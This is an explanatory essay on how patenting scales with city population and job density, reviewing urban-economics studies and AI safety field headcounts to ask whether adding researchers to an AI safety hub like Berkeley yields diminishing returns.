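# City size, invention and congestion: does an AI safety hub reach diminishing returns?

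## Cities, research clusters and where AI safety researchers work

Large cities produce more patents per resident than small ones, but they also have higher rents, longer commutes and more researchers competing for the same jobs. Economists and geographers have studied both patterns for decades, mostly with patent records. The patterns matter to funders of AI safety, a small field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Most of its people seem to work in a handful of cities, and funders have to decide whether to keep expanding the field there.

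Suppose a charitable foundation can pay one more AI safety researcher for three years, to work either in Berkeley, California, where many of the field's organisations have offices, or in Denver. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, lists Denver among the North American cities that have plenty of technology workers but no shared workspace for AI safety. In Berkeley the researcher would have colleagues nearby who might spot a flaw in an experiment in its first week, but housing would cost more than in Denver and many others would be competing for the time of the same senior mentors. In Denver the researcher would have hardly anyone to discuss the work with, but might start a local group.

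The foundation wants to know which choice adds more to the field as a whole, counting both the newcomer's own work and the effect on everyone else's. High average output in Berkeley does not answer this, because adding one more researcher may contribute little even where the existing ones are productive. No study has measured this directly for AI safety.

Two terms need fixing first. A *cluster* is the people working in one research field in one metropolitan area. Boston's biotechnologists form one cluster and its software engineers form another, while San Francisco and Berkeley lie in the same metropolitan area and so share a single AI safety cluster. A *hub* is a city with an established cluster of AI safety researchers and organisations. (The LessWrong essay uses "hub" more narrowly, for a co-working space that serves the field.)

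### Why a field gathers in one place

Part of the explanation is a shared labour market. When many employers in a field are in one city, a worker who loses a job can find another without moving, and an employer who wins a grant can hire quickly. This matters more when employers are small and young, as they are in AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of the field posted on LessWrong, lists 70 organisations doing technical research, of which 67 were still active, with about nine full-time staff each on average. If an organisation of that size closes in Berkeley, its staff can look for work nearby, whereas in Denver they would probably have to leave town or work remotely.

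A big labour market also improves the match between people and jobs, which matters most when jobs need unusual combinations of skills. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, sorted three years of AI safety and security vacancies from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours by the skills they called for. Research was among those skills in 43% of vacancies, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21% and information security in 19%. Only 5% called for both research and information security. An employer looking for both in a city with 20 candidates may have to hire someone with only one. With 500 candidates, the employer is much more likely to find someone with both, and candidates are likewise more likely to find a job that suits them when there are more employers.

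Researchers also learn things from each other that never appear in papers, such as which experiments failed, which software library has a bug, or which official is drafting a rule and wants advice. Suppose one researcher mentions at lunch that a popular test of AI models gives misleading results, and this saves someone at another organisation two weeks of work. Economists call this a *spillover*, meaning a gain in other people's output that the person who causes it is not paid for.

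The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, is an example of an employer moving towards a cluster. In *Announcing our San Francisco office*, the institute gives its reasons for the new office as hiring and closer work with its American counterpart and the wider AI research community. This is evidence of what one employer expected to gain, but it does not show that the office made anyone more productive.

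Housing near the offices is slow to expand, so when more people want to live there, they bid up the rent. Roads and trains are also slow to expand, so each extra commuter slows down the rest. These are *congestion costs*, which rise as more people share a city. Research can also lose output to *crowding*, which has nothing to do with land. Ten people may chase an idea that needed two, or forty juniors may want supervision from five seniors.

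A researcher deciding where to live will normally weigh salary, rent, career prospects and friends, but not the two weeks saved for a stranger or the extra minute added to other people's commutes. Researchers keep moving to Berkeley, which shows that the move looks good to them, but this doesn't settle whether a funder who cares about the whole field should pay for the next one to go there.

### How many people work on AI safety, and where

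*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most recent broad count available, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). About 600 do technical research and about 500 do other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated a total of 400 for 2022. The technical side grew by 21% a year on a curve fitted to 2010–2025. At that rate it would have passed 700 by late 2026, though growth may not have followed the curve.

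The count is rough. For each organisation, the author looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". One organisation appears twice in the technical list. A reader thought the safety team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had more than 40 people, but the data lists 30. The count may also leave out people who work on safety only some of the time.

Another reader noticed that the figures for past years had risen sharply between the two editions, and inferred that the present figure might be too low "by a factor of 50-100%". That would put the technical side at roughly 900 to 1,200 people in 2025. A change in the author's method weakens this inference. In the old model, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while in the new one it has its present size from the day it opened, which inflates the figures for early years. Even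 so, the omissions seem larger than the double counting.

Safety staff at the big AI companies are especially hard to count. Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, reports that Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. If that second-hand figure is right, OpenAI's safety staff alone equal a third of the technical total in the 2025 count. Mentat also notes that the tally has no clear definition of safety work.

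The definition of AI safety can change the estimated size of the field far more than missing some employees would. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications, found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. Its definition includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, which many people in the narrower field would classify elsewhere. That is too many articles for a field of about a thousand people to have written in six years, so the count covers a much larger group. For the narrower field, which funders of AI safety hubs usually have in mind, a sensible working figure is 1,100 people in 2025, though the true number is possibly up to twice that.

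There is even less evidence on cities. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, D.C., as the places where most of the talent works, and gives "honorable mentions" to Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. The list isn't based on a headcount and the essay is undated, so the list is one informed person's impression.

The only numerical split by city comes from job advertisements. *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, an undated LessWrong discussion, includes a tally of the AI safety and policy vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board:

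| Location | Vacancies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 61 | 54% |
| London | 16 | 14% |
| Elsewhere or remote | 35 | 31% |

If people were distributed like those vacancies, San Francisco would have about 600 of the 1,100 and London about 160, but these estimates shouldn't be relied on.

Job postings reflect hiring, so a fast-growing employer counts for more than a stable one of the same size. In the larger set of postings that Zurek analysed, which covered 540 employers, Anthropic (headquartered in San Francisco) and the AI Security Institute (London) together accounted for 13%.

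*Announcing Trajectory Labs* describes a smaller cluster in Toronto, a workspace with more than 30 regular users, some of them volunteers. The nonprofit that runs it began operating in January 2025. A cluster can also be awkwardly spread out within a metropolitan area. In *Fundraising for Mox*, an appeal for a new workspace in San Francisco, Austin wondered, often while stuck in traffic on the bridge between Berkeley and San Francisco, why the safety workspaces were all in Berkeley when so much important AI work happened in San Francisco.

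### Elasticity

Studies of clusters usually report their results as elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. The *cluster-size elasticity* is the percentage change in an inventor's output when their cluster grows by 1%.

Suppose, for illustration, that this elasticity is 0.1. If a cluster grows by 10%, from 1,000 people to 1,100, each inventor's output rises by about 0.1 × 10% = 1%, so someone who would have produced 10 patents in a decade produces about 10.1. For large changes the percentages compound, so doubling the cluster multiplies each inventor's output by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. That is a gain of about 7%, rather than the 10% that simple multiplication would give.

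Elasticities relate percentage changes, so one newcomer is a bigger change in a small cluster. Adding one person enlarges a group of 30 by 3.3% and a group of 600 by less than 0.2%, although the larger group has more colleagues who can benefit.

An elasticity may reflect *sorting*, the tendency of already productive people to move to larger clusters, rather than an effect of cluster size. Sorting would raise output per person in big clusters even if people there learned nothing from each other.

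### Patents as a measure of invention

A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The inventor must first convince a patent office that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to a specialist. A patent count therefore includes only inventions that passed this test and that somebody thought were worth the fees.

Researchers rely on patents largely because the records are detailed, and few other kinds of creative work have records as long and uniform. A US patent lists its inventors, the towns where they live, the filing date, the invention's technical class and the earlier patents it cites. With millions of these records, an economist can count a city's inventions, identify who belongs to which cluster, and follow an inventor from city to city. The economist can also split credit for a patent between cities, so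 one with two inventors in Boston and one in Seattle might count as two thirds for Boston and one third for Seattle.

Patent counts miss many inventions. Companies keep some discoveries secret, programmers release useful code without patenting it, and nobody can patent a mathematical theorem as such. Industries also differ in how often they patent, so a city of drug companies may produce more patents than an equally inventive city of software firms. A plain count gives a trivial patent the same weight as a very valuable one. Economists often correct for this by weighting each patent by the number of later patents that cite it, which helps, but the weights then partly reflect how often each industry cites earlier patents.

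The patent evidence applies to AI safety only by analogy, because the field mainly produces papers, evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves), software, and advice to governments and companies. Hardly any of this would appear in a patent count, and advice to a minister may not appear in any public record.

The analogy between patent inventors and AI safety researchers is strongest for the way people learn. Both groups are specialists working on hard technical problems, often in small teams, so nearby colleagues probably help both. Proximity may be less valuable to safety researchers than to engineers whose employers guard their results, because safety researchers publish much of their work free online, where someone in Denver can read it on the same day as someone in Berkeley. Location may matter more for policy work, since an adviser who wants to meet legislators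 gains from being in Washington regardless of how many other researchers live there.

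## How patenting rises with city population

If patents simply followed people, a metropolitan area with twice the population would produce twice as many. American metropolitan areas do better than that on average, and the pattern is regular enough for researchers to summarise it in one equation:

Y = Y₀ N^β

N is a city's population and Y is its total output, such as the number of patents its residents obtain in a year. The power β is the *scaling exponent*. When β is 1, output grows in proportion to population, so output per person is the same in cities of every size. When β is above 1, output per person rises with city size, and when β is below 1, it falls. The constant Y₀ sets the general level of output for a country. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), an introduction to the subject, plots economic output against population for cities in Brazil and the United States, and the two countries'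 lines have nearly the same slope but different heights.

To estimate β, researchers take logarithms of both sides, which turns the curve into a straight line:

ln Y = ln Y₀ + β ln N

Each city is plotted as a dot on a chart with logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples (the distance from 100,000 people to one million is the same as from one million to ten million). β is the slope of the line fitted to the dots. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the dots.

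### The 2007 estimates

The best-known estimates come from Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*. For the United States they used metropolitan statistical areas, each of which combines a core city with the surrounding counties that send it many commuters. They fitted the line separately for about two dozen quantities, from patents to petrol stations. These are the results closest to research, with a comparison for wages:

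| Quantity | Exponent | 95% confidence interval | Areas | Extra per resident when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents, US 2001 | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 | 331 | 21% |
| Inventors, US 2001 | 1.25 | 1.22–1.27 | 331 | 19% |
| Private research and development jobs, US 2002 | 1.34 | 1.29–1.39 | 266 | 27% |
| Research and development establishments, US 1997 | 1.19 | 1.14–1.22 | 287 | 14% |
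| Research and development jobs, China 2002 | 1.26 | 1.18–1.43 | 295 | 20% |
| Total wages, US 2002 | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 | 361 | 9% |

The last column is calculated from the exponent. Suppose an area of one million people obtains 1,000 patents a year. With β = 1.27, an area of two million should obtain about 2^1.27 = 2.41 times as many, or 2,410. That is about 1.21 patents per thousand residents instead of 1, or 21% more per person. Using the two ends of the confidence interval for β gives 19% and 22%. An area with ten times the population should obtain 86% more patents per person.

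Housing and total employment, by contrast, rose in proportion to population, with exponents of almost exactly 1. Petrol stations had an exponent of 0.77, so larger cities have fewer of them per resident.

The exponent for research jobs is less certain than the one for patents. *Invention in the city* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky, 2007) also estimated it, using American private-sector research employment in 2002, and found 1.19 with a standard error of 0.05. That implies an interval of roughly 1.09 to 1.28, which doesn't overlap with the interval in the table, although the two papers share two authors. Their estimates for patents are close, at 1.27 and 1.29.

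### More inventors, or more productive ones?

For someone deciding where to place a researcher, the most useful result in the table is that patents and inventors grow with city population at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 1.27 and 1.25. The difference of about 0.02 means that a doubling of population goes with only about 1.4% more patents per inventor. Nearly all of the 21% increase in patents per resident comes from large cities having a bigger share of residents who invent.

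*Invention in the city* compared two explanations for this. Bettencourt and colleagues identified some 2.1 million inventors from the roughly 2.9 million US patents granted from 1980 to 2001, and placed them in 331 metropolitan areas by home town. One explanation is that inventors make up the same share of every city's population, but those in large cities invent more because they have more potential collaborators. The number of possible pairs among N people is N(N − 1)/2, which grows almost with the square of N, so even a small part of that growth could push the exponent above 1. The other explanation is that inventors are equally productive everywhere, but large cities have disproportionately many of them.

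The data favoured the explanation that larger cities have disproportionately more inventors, rather than more productive ones. The number of inventors scaled with population with an exponent of 1.24, while the exponent for patents per inventor was 0.028, too small to distinguish from zero. Collaboration didn't explain the pattern either, since patents rose less than in proportion to the number of co-inventing links in a city, with an exponent of 0.82. Average team size had almost no correlation with population (about 0.09), so it is unlikely that larger teams in larger cities hid a productivity gain by spreading each patent over more names.

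Large cities may still help inventors despite this result. The authors concede that they can't tell from their data whether large cities attract inventors from elsewhere or turn residents into inventors. If large cities create new inventors, the average can hide a gain in the output of existing ones. Suppose 100 inventors in a small city obtain one patent each, and would obtain 1.2 each in a large one. If the large city also leads 50 more residents to invent, and they obtain 0.6 patents each, its 150 inventors have 150 patents and the average is still one. To rule this out, a study has to follow the same inventors as their surroundings change.

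Other countries give a more varied picture. Fritsch and Wyrwich (2020), in *Is innovation (increasingly) concentrated in large cities?*, compared 14 countries using 1,264 regions, including rural ones. They split the credit for a joint patent among its inventors, whereas *Invention in the city* counted it in full in every metropolitan area where an inventor lived. Their estimates for 2008–2014 include these:

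| Country | Exponent of patents on population | Exponent of patents on number of inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| United States | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| South Korea | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| Germany | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| Switzerland | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Canada | 0.86 | 0.87 |

A figure of 1 in the last column means that inventors are equally productive in regions with many inventors and regions with few. Only Japan and South Korea were clearly above 1. The 2007 American finding on productivity per inventor therefore holds up well in other countries, but the American exponent for population does not. Doubling a region's population was associated with about 36% more patents per resident in the United States, 11% more in Britain and 9% fewer in Canada.

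When Fritsch and Wyrwich looked only at areas with more than 500,000 people, the British exponent fell to about 0.97, so among large British areas, patents per person did not rise with population. Cambridgeshire, which doesn't count as a large metropolitan area, produced 8.7% of British patents in 2014, nearly nine times its share of the population. Patenting also varied widely among large American metropolitan areas. The three largest had 17% of the population and 16% of the patents, while the three most inventive large ones had 5% of the population and 23% of the patents.

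*Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation* reports that patent applications rose roughly in proportion to population across 22 countries. We would expect this if large cities mostly gather inventors who would have patented anyway, since a country can't draw people from other countries as easily as a city draws them from its surroundings. But this is weak support, because the fit was loose and countries differ in so many other ways.

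### Where a city ends

Every exponent depends on where researchers draw city boundaries. They can count Cambridge with or without its commuter villages, and Liverpool and Manchester are close enough that some maps merge them.

Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, tested how much the definition of a city matters in England and Wales. They started with 8,850 wards, the small districts that elect local councillors. First they joined neighbouring wards wherever each had more than a chosen number of residents per hectare. Then they added outlying wards that sent more than a chosen share of their commuters to the resulting city. By varying both thresholds and the minimum size of a city, they drew more than 20,000 maps and estimated exponents on them.

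Most quantities, including total income, rose about in proportion to population under every set of city boundaries tested. The exponent for patents, however, changed with both the boundaries and the minimum population. It was reliably above 1 when all places above 10,000 people were included, but with a minimum of 50,000, the data no longer ruled out proportionality. A power law should hold at every scale, so changing the minimum should make little difference.

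Patents are spread very unevenly, which is part of what makes the relationship with population hard to fit. Some English and Welsh places with more than 180,000 people had no recorded patent in ten years, while some with fewer than 2,000 had at least one. Because zero has no logarithm, the fit leaves out places without patents. The places with the most patents for their size were university towns and business centres such as Cambridge, Guildford and Slough.

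Defenders of the scaling law can fairly reply to some of this that their theory concerns people who can meet regularly, so it should be tested on whole labour markets rather than on maps that separate cities from their suburbs. Bettencourt and colleagues chose commuting-based areas for this reason. But many of the maps that Arcaute and colleagues drew were also based on commuting, and the official European zones that the 2007 study used didn't give the expected exponents in England and Wales either.

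A better defence of the American estimate is that England and Wales are an unusual test. London dominates a small and closely connected country, and Arcaute and colleagues suggest that it may belong with other world cities instead of on the same line as Leeds. This defence would preserve the American estimate, but it implies that the exponent depends on the country, so a funder comparing San Francisco with London could not use one number for both.

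### How much population explains

On a chart of city totals against population, the dots usually lie close to the fitted line, but much of that closeness arises because a city's total is its amount per person multiplied by its population, which puts population on both axes. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, showed this with the economic output of 366 American metropolitan areas. The fitted line accounted for 96% of the variation in total output (statisticians call this share R²). Shalizi calculated that it would have accounted for 94% even if output per person were unrelated to city size. Population accounted for only 24% of the variation in output per person.

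Shalizi had no access to the patent data, but the same step works with the published figures. In the 2007 study, the line had an exponent of 1.27 and accounted for 72% of the variation in total patents. Plotting patents per person instead lowers the slope to 0.27 but leaves the scatter around the line unchanged, so population explains only about 10% of the variation in patents per person.

The scatter is also large in practical terms. If population varies about as much across the patent sample as it does across Shalizi's, a typical metropolitan area's patents per resident differ from the line's prediction by a factor of about 2.3. A city would have to be more than 20 times larger to gain that much from size alone.

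Shalizi also couldn't tell from the data whether output follows a power law or another curve, such as one in which output per person eventually stops rising. This matters for diminishing returns because, under a power law, every doubling of population brings the same percentage gain, however large the city already is. For the 133 areas with complete data, he also controlled for the share of output from four industries: information technology, finance, professional and technical services, and company management. The remaining exponent for output per person was −0.003, with a standard error of 0.028. On this evidence, large cities are richer because of their industries, and population adds nothing further.

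City size might have its effect by attracting those industries. Shalizi thought this implausible because it implies that adding people to a city would automatically change its mix of industries. His test can't settle the matter, because industries and population grow together over decades. If Shalizi is right, assessing a city for AI safety would mean checking whether it has the field's employers and related specialists, since its population would be a poor guide to either.

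Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, questioned the fitting method. Least squares on logarithmic axes gives a town the same weight as a large city. Because there are far more small places, they largely determine the slope, even where most people live in a few big cities. The method also assumes that cities scatter around the line by the same percentage whatever their size.

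To see whether such assumptions matter, they fitted five statistical models to 15 datasets. For patents in 218 large cities from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the estimated exponent ranged from 1.08 to 1.29 depending on the model. They then compared the best models with versions that fixed the exponent at 1, and classed patents as proportional to population in both the OECD cities and Britain. The exponent for American economic output was still above 1. They had no American patent data, so they didn't test the exponent of 1.27.

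Leitão and colleagues' verdict on the OECD cities is weaker than it sounds. The least-squares estimate was 1.29, the same as in *Invention in the city*, but its margin of error was 0.27, so the data could hardly have shown a difference from 1 even if there was one. The British estimate was 0.99 with a margin of 0.12, which is harder to reconcile with the American figure. All five models also failed the goodness-of-fit test on the patent data, so these margins are only a rough guide. They point out that this doesn't refute the scaling law, because a model with a different pattern of scatter might still fit.

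Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, offer a more general defence. They argue that output per person reflects both an effect of size that all cities share and factors particular to each city. Researchers should estimate the shared effect first and then study how far each city departs from it. On this view, Cambridge doesn't contradict the law, because the law describes an average and Cambridge is a large departure from it. With enough cities, the slope can also be estimated precisely even when individual cities lie far from the line. The American average of about 21% per doubling can therefore be valid but a poor guide to any one city.

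### A few prolific residents

A handful of people can raise an average. In the example of the two-million city, residents obtained 410 more patents than proportionality would give. If 200 exceptional inventors there each obtained two extra patents a year, they would account for 400 of those, and almost none of the other residents would have gained anything. The sociologist Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues have raised this objection to scaling laws in general, arguing that inequality within cities produces much of the effect.

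In American cities, patents per inventor barely rise with city size, which limits how much of large cities' advantage can come from star inventors with long lists of patents. If stars explained the advantage, the average would rise with city size, unless ordinary inventors in large cities patented less. But inventors are a tiny minority, about three in every thousand metropolitan residents in 2000, going by the totals in *Invention in the city*. The exponent for patents therefore describes what a very small and unusual group does and where it lives.

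If large cities reliably attract or produce more exceptional people, it is reasonable to count this as an effect of size when describing cities. But a funder hiring one researcher may not get an exceptional one, and an average that depends on exceptional people would then overstate what to expect.

### When one city grows

All these exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same time, so they don't by themselves show that a city that doubles its population will end up with 21% more patents per person. The 2007 study encouraged readers to treat them as a forecast by presenting scaling as a guide to how a city changes, on average, as it gains or loses people. Bettencourt told Scientific American, for *If You Can Make it There…* (2007), that the laws gave some suggestion of how "your city will behave as it grows".

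A small example shows why the forecast can fail. Suppose a town of 100,000 people obtains 100 patents a year, and a city of one million obtains 1,862, partly because someone founded a great university there a century ago. On logarithmic axes, the line through these two points has a slope of 1.27. Now suppose that patents in each place have always grown in proportion to population. If the town grows to one million people, it will obtain 1,000 patents a year, rather than the 1,862 the line predicts. The slope also overstates how fast patents in the city grow with its population.

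Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, put this in general form. Let x be the logarithm of a city's population, β its own exponent as it grows, and α the level of its own line. Then the exponent from a comparison across cities is

β(across cities) = average β + Cov(x, α)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (β − average β)x)/Var(x)

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise together, and Var is the variance. The second term is positive when larger cities also have higher levels of patenting for other reasons, such as the old university. In the example it equals 0.27 and accounts for the entire difference from 1. The third term reflects differences in how cities respond to growth. A comparison across cities gives the average city's path only if the last two terms are zero or cancel each other out.

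Exponents measured across cities often differ from those measured within a city over time. For 19 cities with long records, Marquis and Barthelemy found that built-up area had an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7 across cities, which suggests that cities become denser as they grow. But over time, each city's area grew roughly in proportion to its population, though the rate sometimes changed once. For total wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015, the exponent across cities stayed near 1.13, while the average exponent within cities was between 4 and 5. They cite similar findings by Keuschnigg, whose wage data also showed a regular overall pattern even though individual cities followed very different paths.

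The wage figure looks like a devastating contradiction, but it has a fairly dull explanation, which Bettencourt and colleagues gave in a 2020 paper that Marquis and Barthelemy discuss. Wages per person rise across a whole country over time, through inflation and general growth, whatever happens to any one city's population. If that national trend is η per year and a city's population grows by γ per year, the city's own exponent comes out at roughly

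β(within a city) ≈ β(across cities) + η/γ

If wages rise 3% a year everywhere and a city grows by 1%, the exponent is 1.13 + 3, or about 4.1. In a city that hardly grows, it becomes very large. Bettencourt's later position is thus more careful than the 2007 quotation. A city's raw history mixes the effect of its size with national trends, so comparing cities is still the better way to isolate the effect of size.

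Marquis and Barthelemy accept the algebra but reject that conclusion. They regard the paths of individual cities as the basic facts and the line across cities as a by-product, and they argue that the two agree only under rare conditions. The evidence on whether removing national trends makes them agree is mixed. Marquis and Barthelemy review a study by Ribeiro and colleagues of more than 5,000 Brazilian cities. For economic output, the adjusted exponents within cities clustered around the exponent across cities, but for the length of water pipes they did not.

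Both sides therefore agree that one can't predict a city's future directly from the line relating patenting to population. They disagree about whether the line shows an effect of size once the trends are removed, and neither the wage data nor the land data can be used to settle that for patents. Even removing a national trend perfectly would still leave the old university's effect on patenting in the data.

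The distinction also matters when people move between cities. Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2025), in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, note that if productivity rises more than in proportion to city size, a shift of population towards large cities raises national output, and a slowdown in that shift holds it back. This requires that moving makes people more productive, and *Invention in the city* gives little sign that it does. If an inventor moves from Eugene, Oregon, to Philadelphia and keeps patenting at the average rate, those patents count towards Philadelphia's total instead of Eugene's, and the national total stays the same.

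## How patenting rises with density, and where it peaks

Two cities of the same size can differ greatly in density. Suppose two metropolitan areas each have 750,000 people and 500,000 jobs, but one has built on 200 square miles and the other on 400. The compact area has 2,500 jobs per square mile and the spread-out one has 1,250, a difference that a scaling exponent based on population doesn't capture. Someone in the compact area has about twice as many potential colleagues and employers within a mile, so if invention depends on people meeting, density may matter more than population. A city can also gain people without becoming denser by building outwards, as the cities that Marquis and Barthelemy followed generally did.

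### A comparison of 280 metropolitan areas

The best-known estimate of how density affects patenting is in Carlino, Chatterjee and Hunt's *Urban Density and the Rate of Invention* (2006). They assigned each of about 534,000 US patents from the 1990s to the metropolitan area where its first-named inventor lived, then calculated patents per resident for 280 areas. San Jose had about 17 patents a year per 10,000 people, while McAllen, Texas, had 0.07.

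Density here means the number of jobs in an area divided by its built-up land. Only 12% of the land in American metropolitan counties was urban in 1990, so dividing by all of the land would have greatly understated the density of a city surrounded by desert.

They then estimated how patenting varied with density, controlling for the number of jobs, the share of adults with a degree, college enrolment, research spending at universities and federal laboratories, and the number of private laboratories. They also controlled for the mix of industries, the kinds of technology residents had patented in the 1980s, recent job growth and region.

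The elasticity of patents per person with respect to job density was 0.195. The paper describes this as about 20% more patents per person when density doubles, but with compounding the increase is about 14% (2^0.195 = 1.14). The 95% confidence interval for the elasticity runs from about 0.02 to 0.37, so doubling density could go with 2% to 29% more patents per person. When workers were counted by where they lived instead of where they worked, the elasticity was 0.17 and no longer significant at the 5% level.

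Patenting was much more strongly related to education than to density. A 10% rise in the share of graduates, for example from 20% of adults to 22%, went with 8.6% more patents per person, while a 10% rise in density went with about 2% more. The densest area in the sample had 12 times the job density of the sparsest, which would imply about 63% more patents per person. San Jose had more than 200 times as many patents per person as McAllen, so density can explain only a small part of the gap between them.

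For a research field, being near other specialists seems to matter more than being in a crowded place. Carlino and colleagues measured the density of professional jobs separately from the density of all other jobs. Professional jobs are a broad census group that includes scientists, engineers, teachers and lawyers. When both densities were in the same regression, only the density of professional jobs had a clear positive relationship with patenting.

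### Does density cause patenting?

Patenting could also cause density, if inventive cities attract employers and fill up. To reduce this problem, the study measured density in 1989, before almost all of the patents it counted. It also tested whether density predicted later patenting and whether patenting predicted later density. Density in 1989 predicted patenting in the 1990s with an elasticity of 0.43, after allowing for patenting in the late 1970s. Patenting in the late 1970s had almost no power to predict density in the 1990s (−0.01), after allowing for density in 1989. This comparison doesn't settle the direction of causation, because density changes slowly and the 1989 figure already includes any effect that patenting had on it during the 1980s.

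A stronger test uses *instruments*, which are variables that affect density but have no other influence on patenting. The instruments were winter sunshine, temperature, terrain, older figures for land and employment, and the numbers of restaurants, museums and crimes per person. The estimates stayed close to the original ones. But sunshine and restaurants may attract inventive people directly, which would make them poor instruments. Controlling for degrees solves only part of this problem, because few graduates are inventors. With built-up land in 1970 as an instrument, the elasticity was slightly higher but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

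Alternatively, companies in dense cities might patent more without inventing more, because secrets leak easily to nearby firms. The authors built an index of how well trade secrecy works in each area's industries, and found no sign that differences in secrecy explained the result.

Reverse causation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the relationship. Sorting is harder to rule out, because the data are at the city level and don't track whether an inventor's output changes after a move to a denser city.

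### The estimated peak

A single elasticity implies that every doubling of density brings the same percentage gain. To let the gain shrink, or turn into a loss, the authors added the square of the logarithm of density:

ln P = a ln D + b (ln D)² + other terms

P is patents per person and D is jobs per square mile. The elasticity now depends on density and equals a + 2b ln D. With their estimates of a = 4.138 and b = −0.269, it reaches zero when ln D = 4.138/0.538 = 7.69, which is a density of about 2,190 jobs per square mile. Below that density, patents per person rise with density, and above it they fall. These values follow from the two coefficients:

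| Jobs per square mile | Elasticity at that density | Patents per person, compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 408 (sparsest area) | 0.90 | 53% lower |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 15% lower |
| 1,727 (average) | 0.13 | 2% lower |
| 2,190 (peak) | 0 | – |
| 3,000 | −0.17 | 3% lower |
| 5,021 (densest area) | −0.45 | 17% lower |

Baltimore and Philadelphia were almost exactly at the peak, and about a quarter of the sample, some 70 areas, was denser. The 95% confidence interval for the peak runs from 1,418 to 3,384 jobs per square mile. If the peak were at the lower end, more than half of the areas would probably be above it, while hardly any would be if it were at the upper end.

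The evidence that the gains run out is stronger than the evidence that patenting falls afterwards. A curve of this shape has to fall after its peak, so it can show a decline even if patenting actually levels off. The curve is also very flat near the top, with predicted patenting within 4% of the maximum at every density from 1,500 to 3,000. Carlino and colleagues associate the diminishing returns with congestion, but they had no data on rents or commuting times to check this.

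Fewer areas were past the peak when only scientists and engineers were counted. That peak came at 57 of them per square mile, a density that only about 8% of the areas exceeded. A city can therefore be past the peak for jobs in general but still below the one for scientists and engineers.

### Why large cities do worse here than in the scaling studies

In the same regressions, patents per person peak at a city size of about 500,000 jobs or 750,000 people, roughly the size of Austin in 1990. Carlino and colleagues conclude that areas with fewer than a million people patent more per person, other things equal. Their coefficients imply that an area of one million people would have less than 1% fewer patents per person than one at the peak, an area of two million about 4% fewer, and an area of five million about 16% fewer. The estimate of the peak is also imprecise, with an interval from about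 360,000 to 1.6 million people.

This seems to contradict the scaling studies, in which patents per person keep rising with population. The results differ mainly because Carlino and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates, laboratories and density, comparing large and small cities that were equal in all three. A scaling exponent compares cities as they are, so it includes the effects of the larger share of graduates, extra laboratories and higher density that large cities may have.

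Suppose one city has twice the population of another, a 10% higher share of graduates and 25% higher density. On their estimates, the higher share of graduates would be associated with 8.6% more patents per person and the higher density with about 4% more, or 13% together. That is more than half of the 21% that the American scaling exponent predicts for a doubling of population, before counting any difference in laboratories or industries. When they included population without its square, they estimated an elasticity of only 0.03, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The corresponding slope in the 2007 scaling study, which had no controls, was 0.27. Shalizi similarly found that the effect of population on economic output disappeared once he controlled for four industries.

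The controls may remove too much of the effect of city size, since a city may attract graduates and laboratories by being large. This matters for predicting how a city would change if it grew, but it matters less to a foundation choosing between Berkeley and Denver, because its new hire will be a researcher in either place. The controlled estimates are therefore closer to what the foundation needs, though they still compare whole cities.

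### Weighting patents by citations

The city size at which patenting peaks depends heavily on how researchers count patents. Carlino and Hunt (2009), in *What Explains the Quantity and Quality of Local Inventive Activity?*, repeated the analysis on the same 280 areas and also weighted patents by citations, including those from foreign patents. About half of the patents had no citations, so the weighting gives more weight to a minority of influential inventions.

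The elasticity for density hardly changed. It was 0.221 for plain counts and 0.217 for weighted ones, or about 16% more per doubling in both cases. The peaks moved as follows:

| Measure of invention | Peak density (jobs per square mile) | Peak population |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count, 2006 study | 2,190 | 750,000 |
| Plain count, 2009 study | 2,285–2,458 | 720,000–760,000 |
| Weighted by citations, 2009 study | 2,017–2,086 | 1.5–1.8 million |

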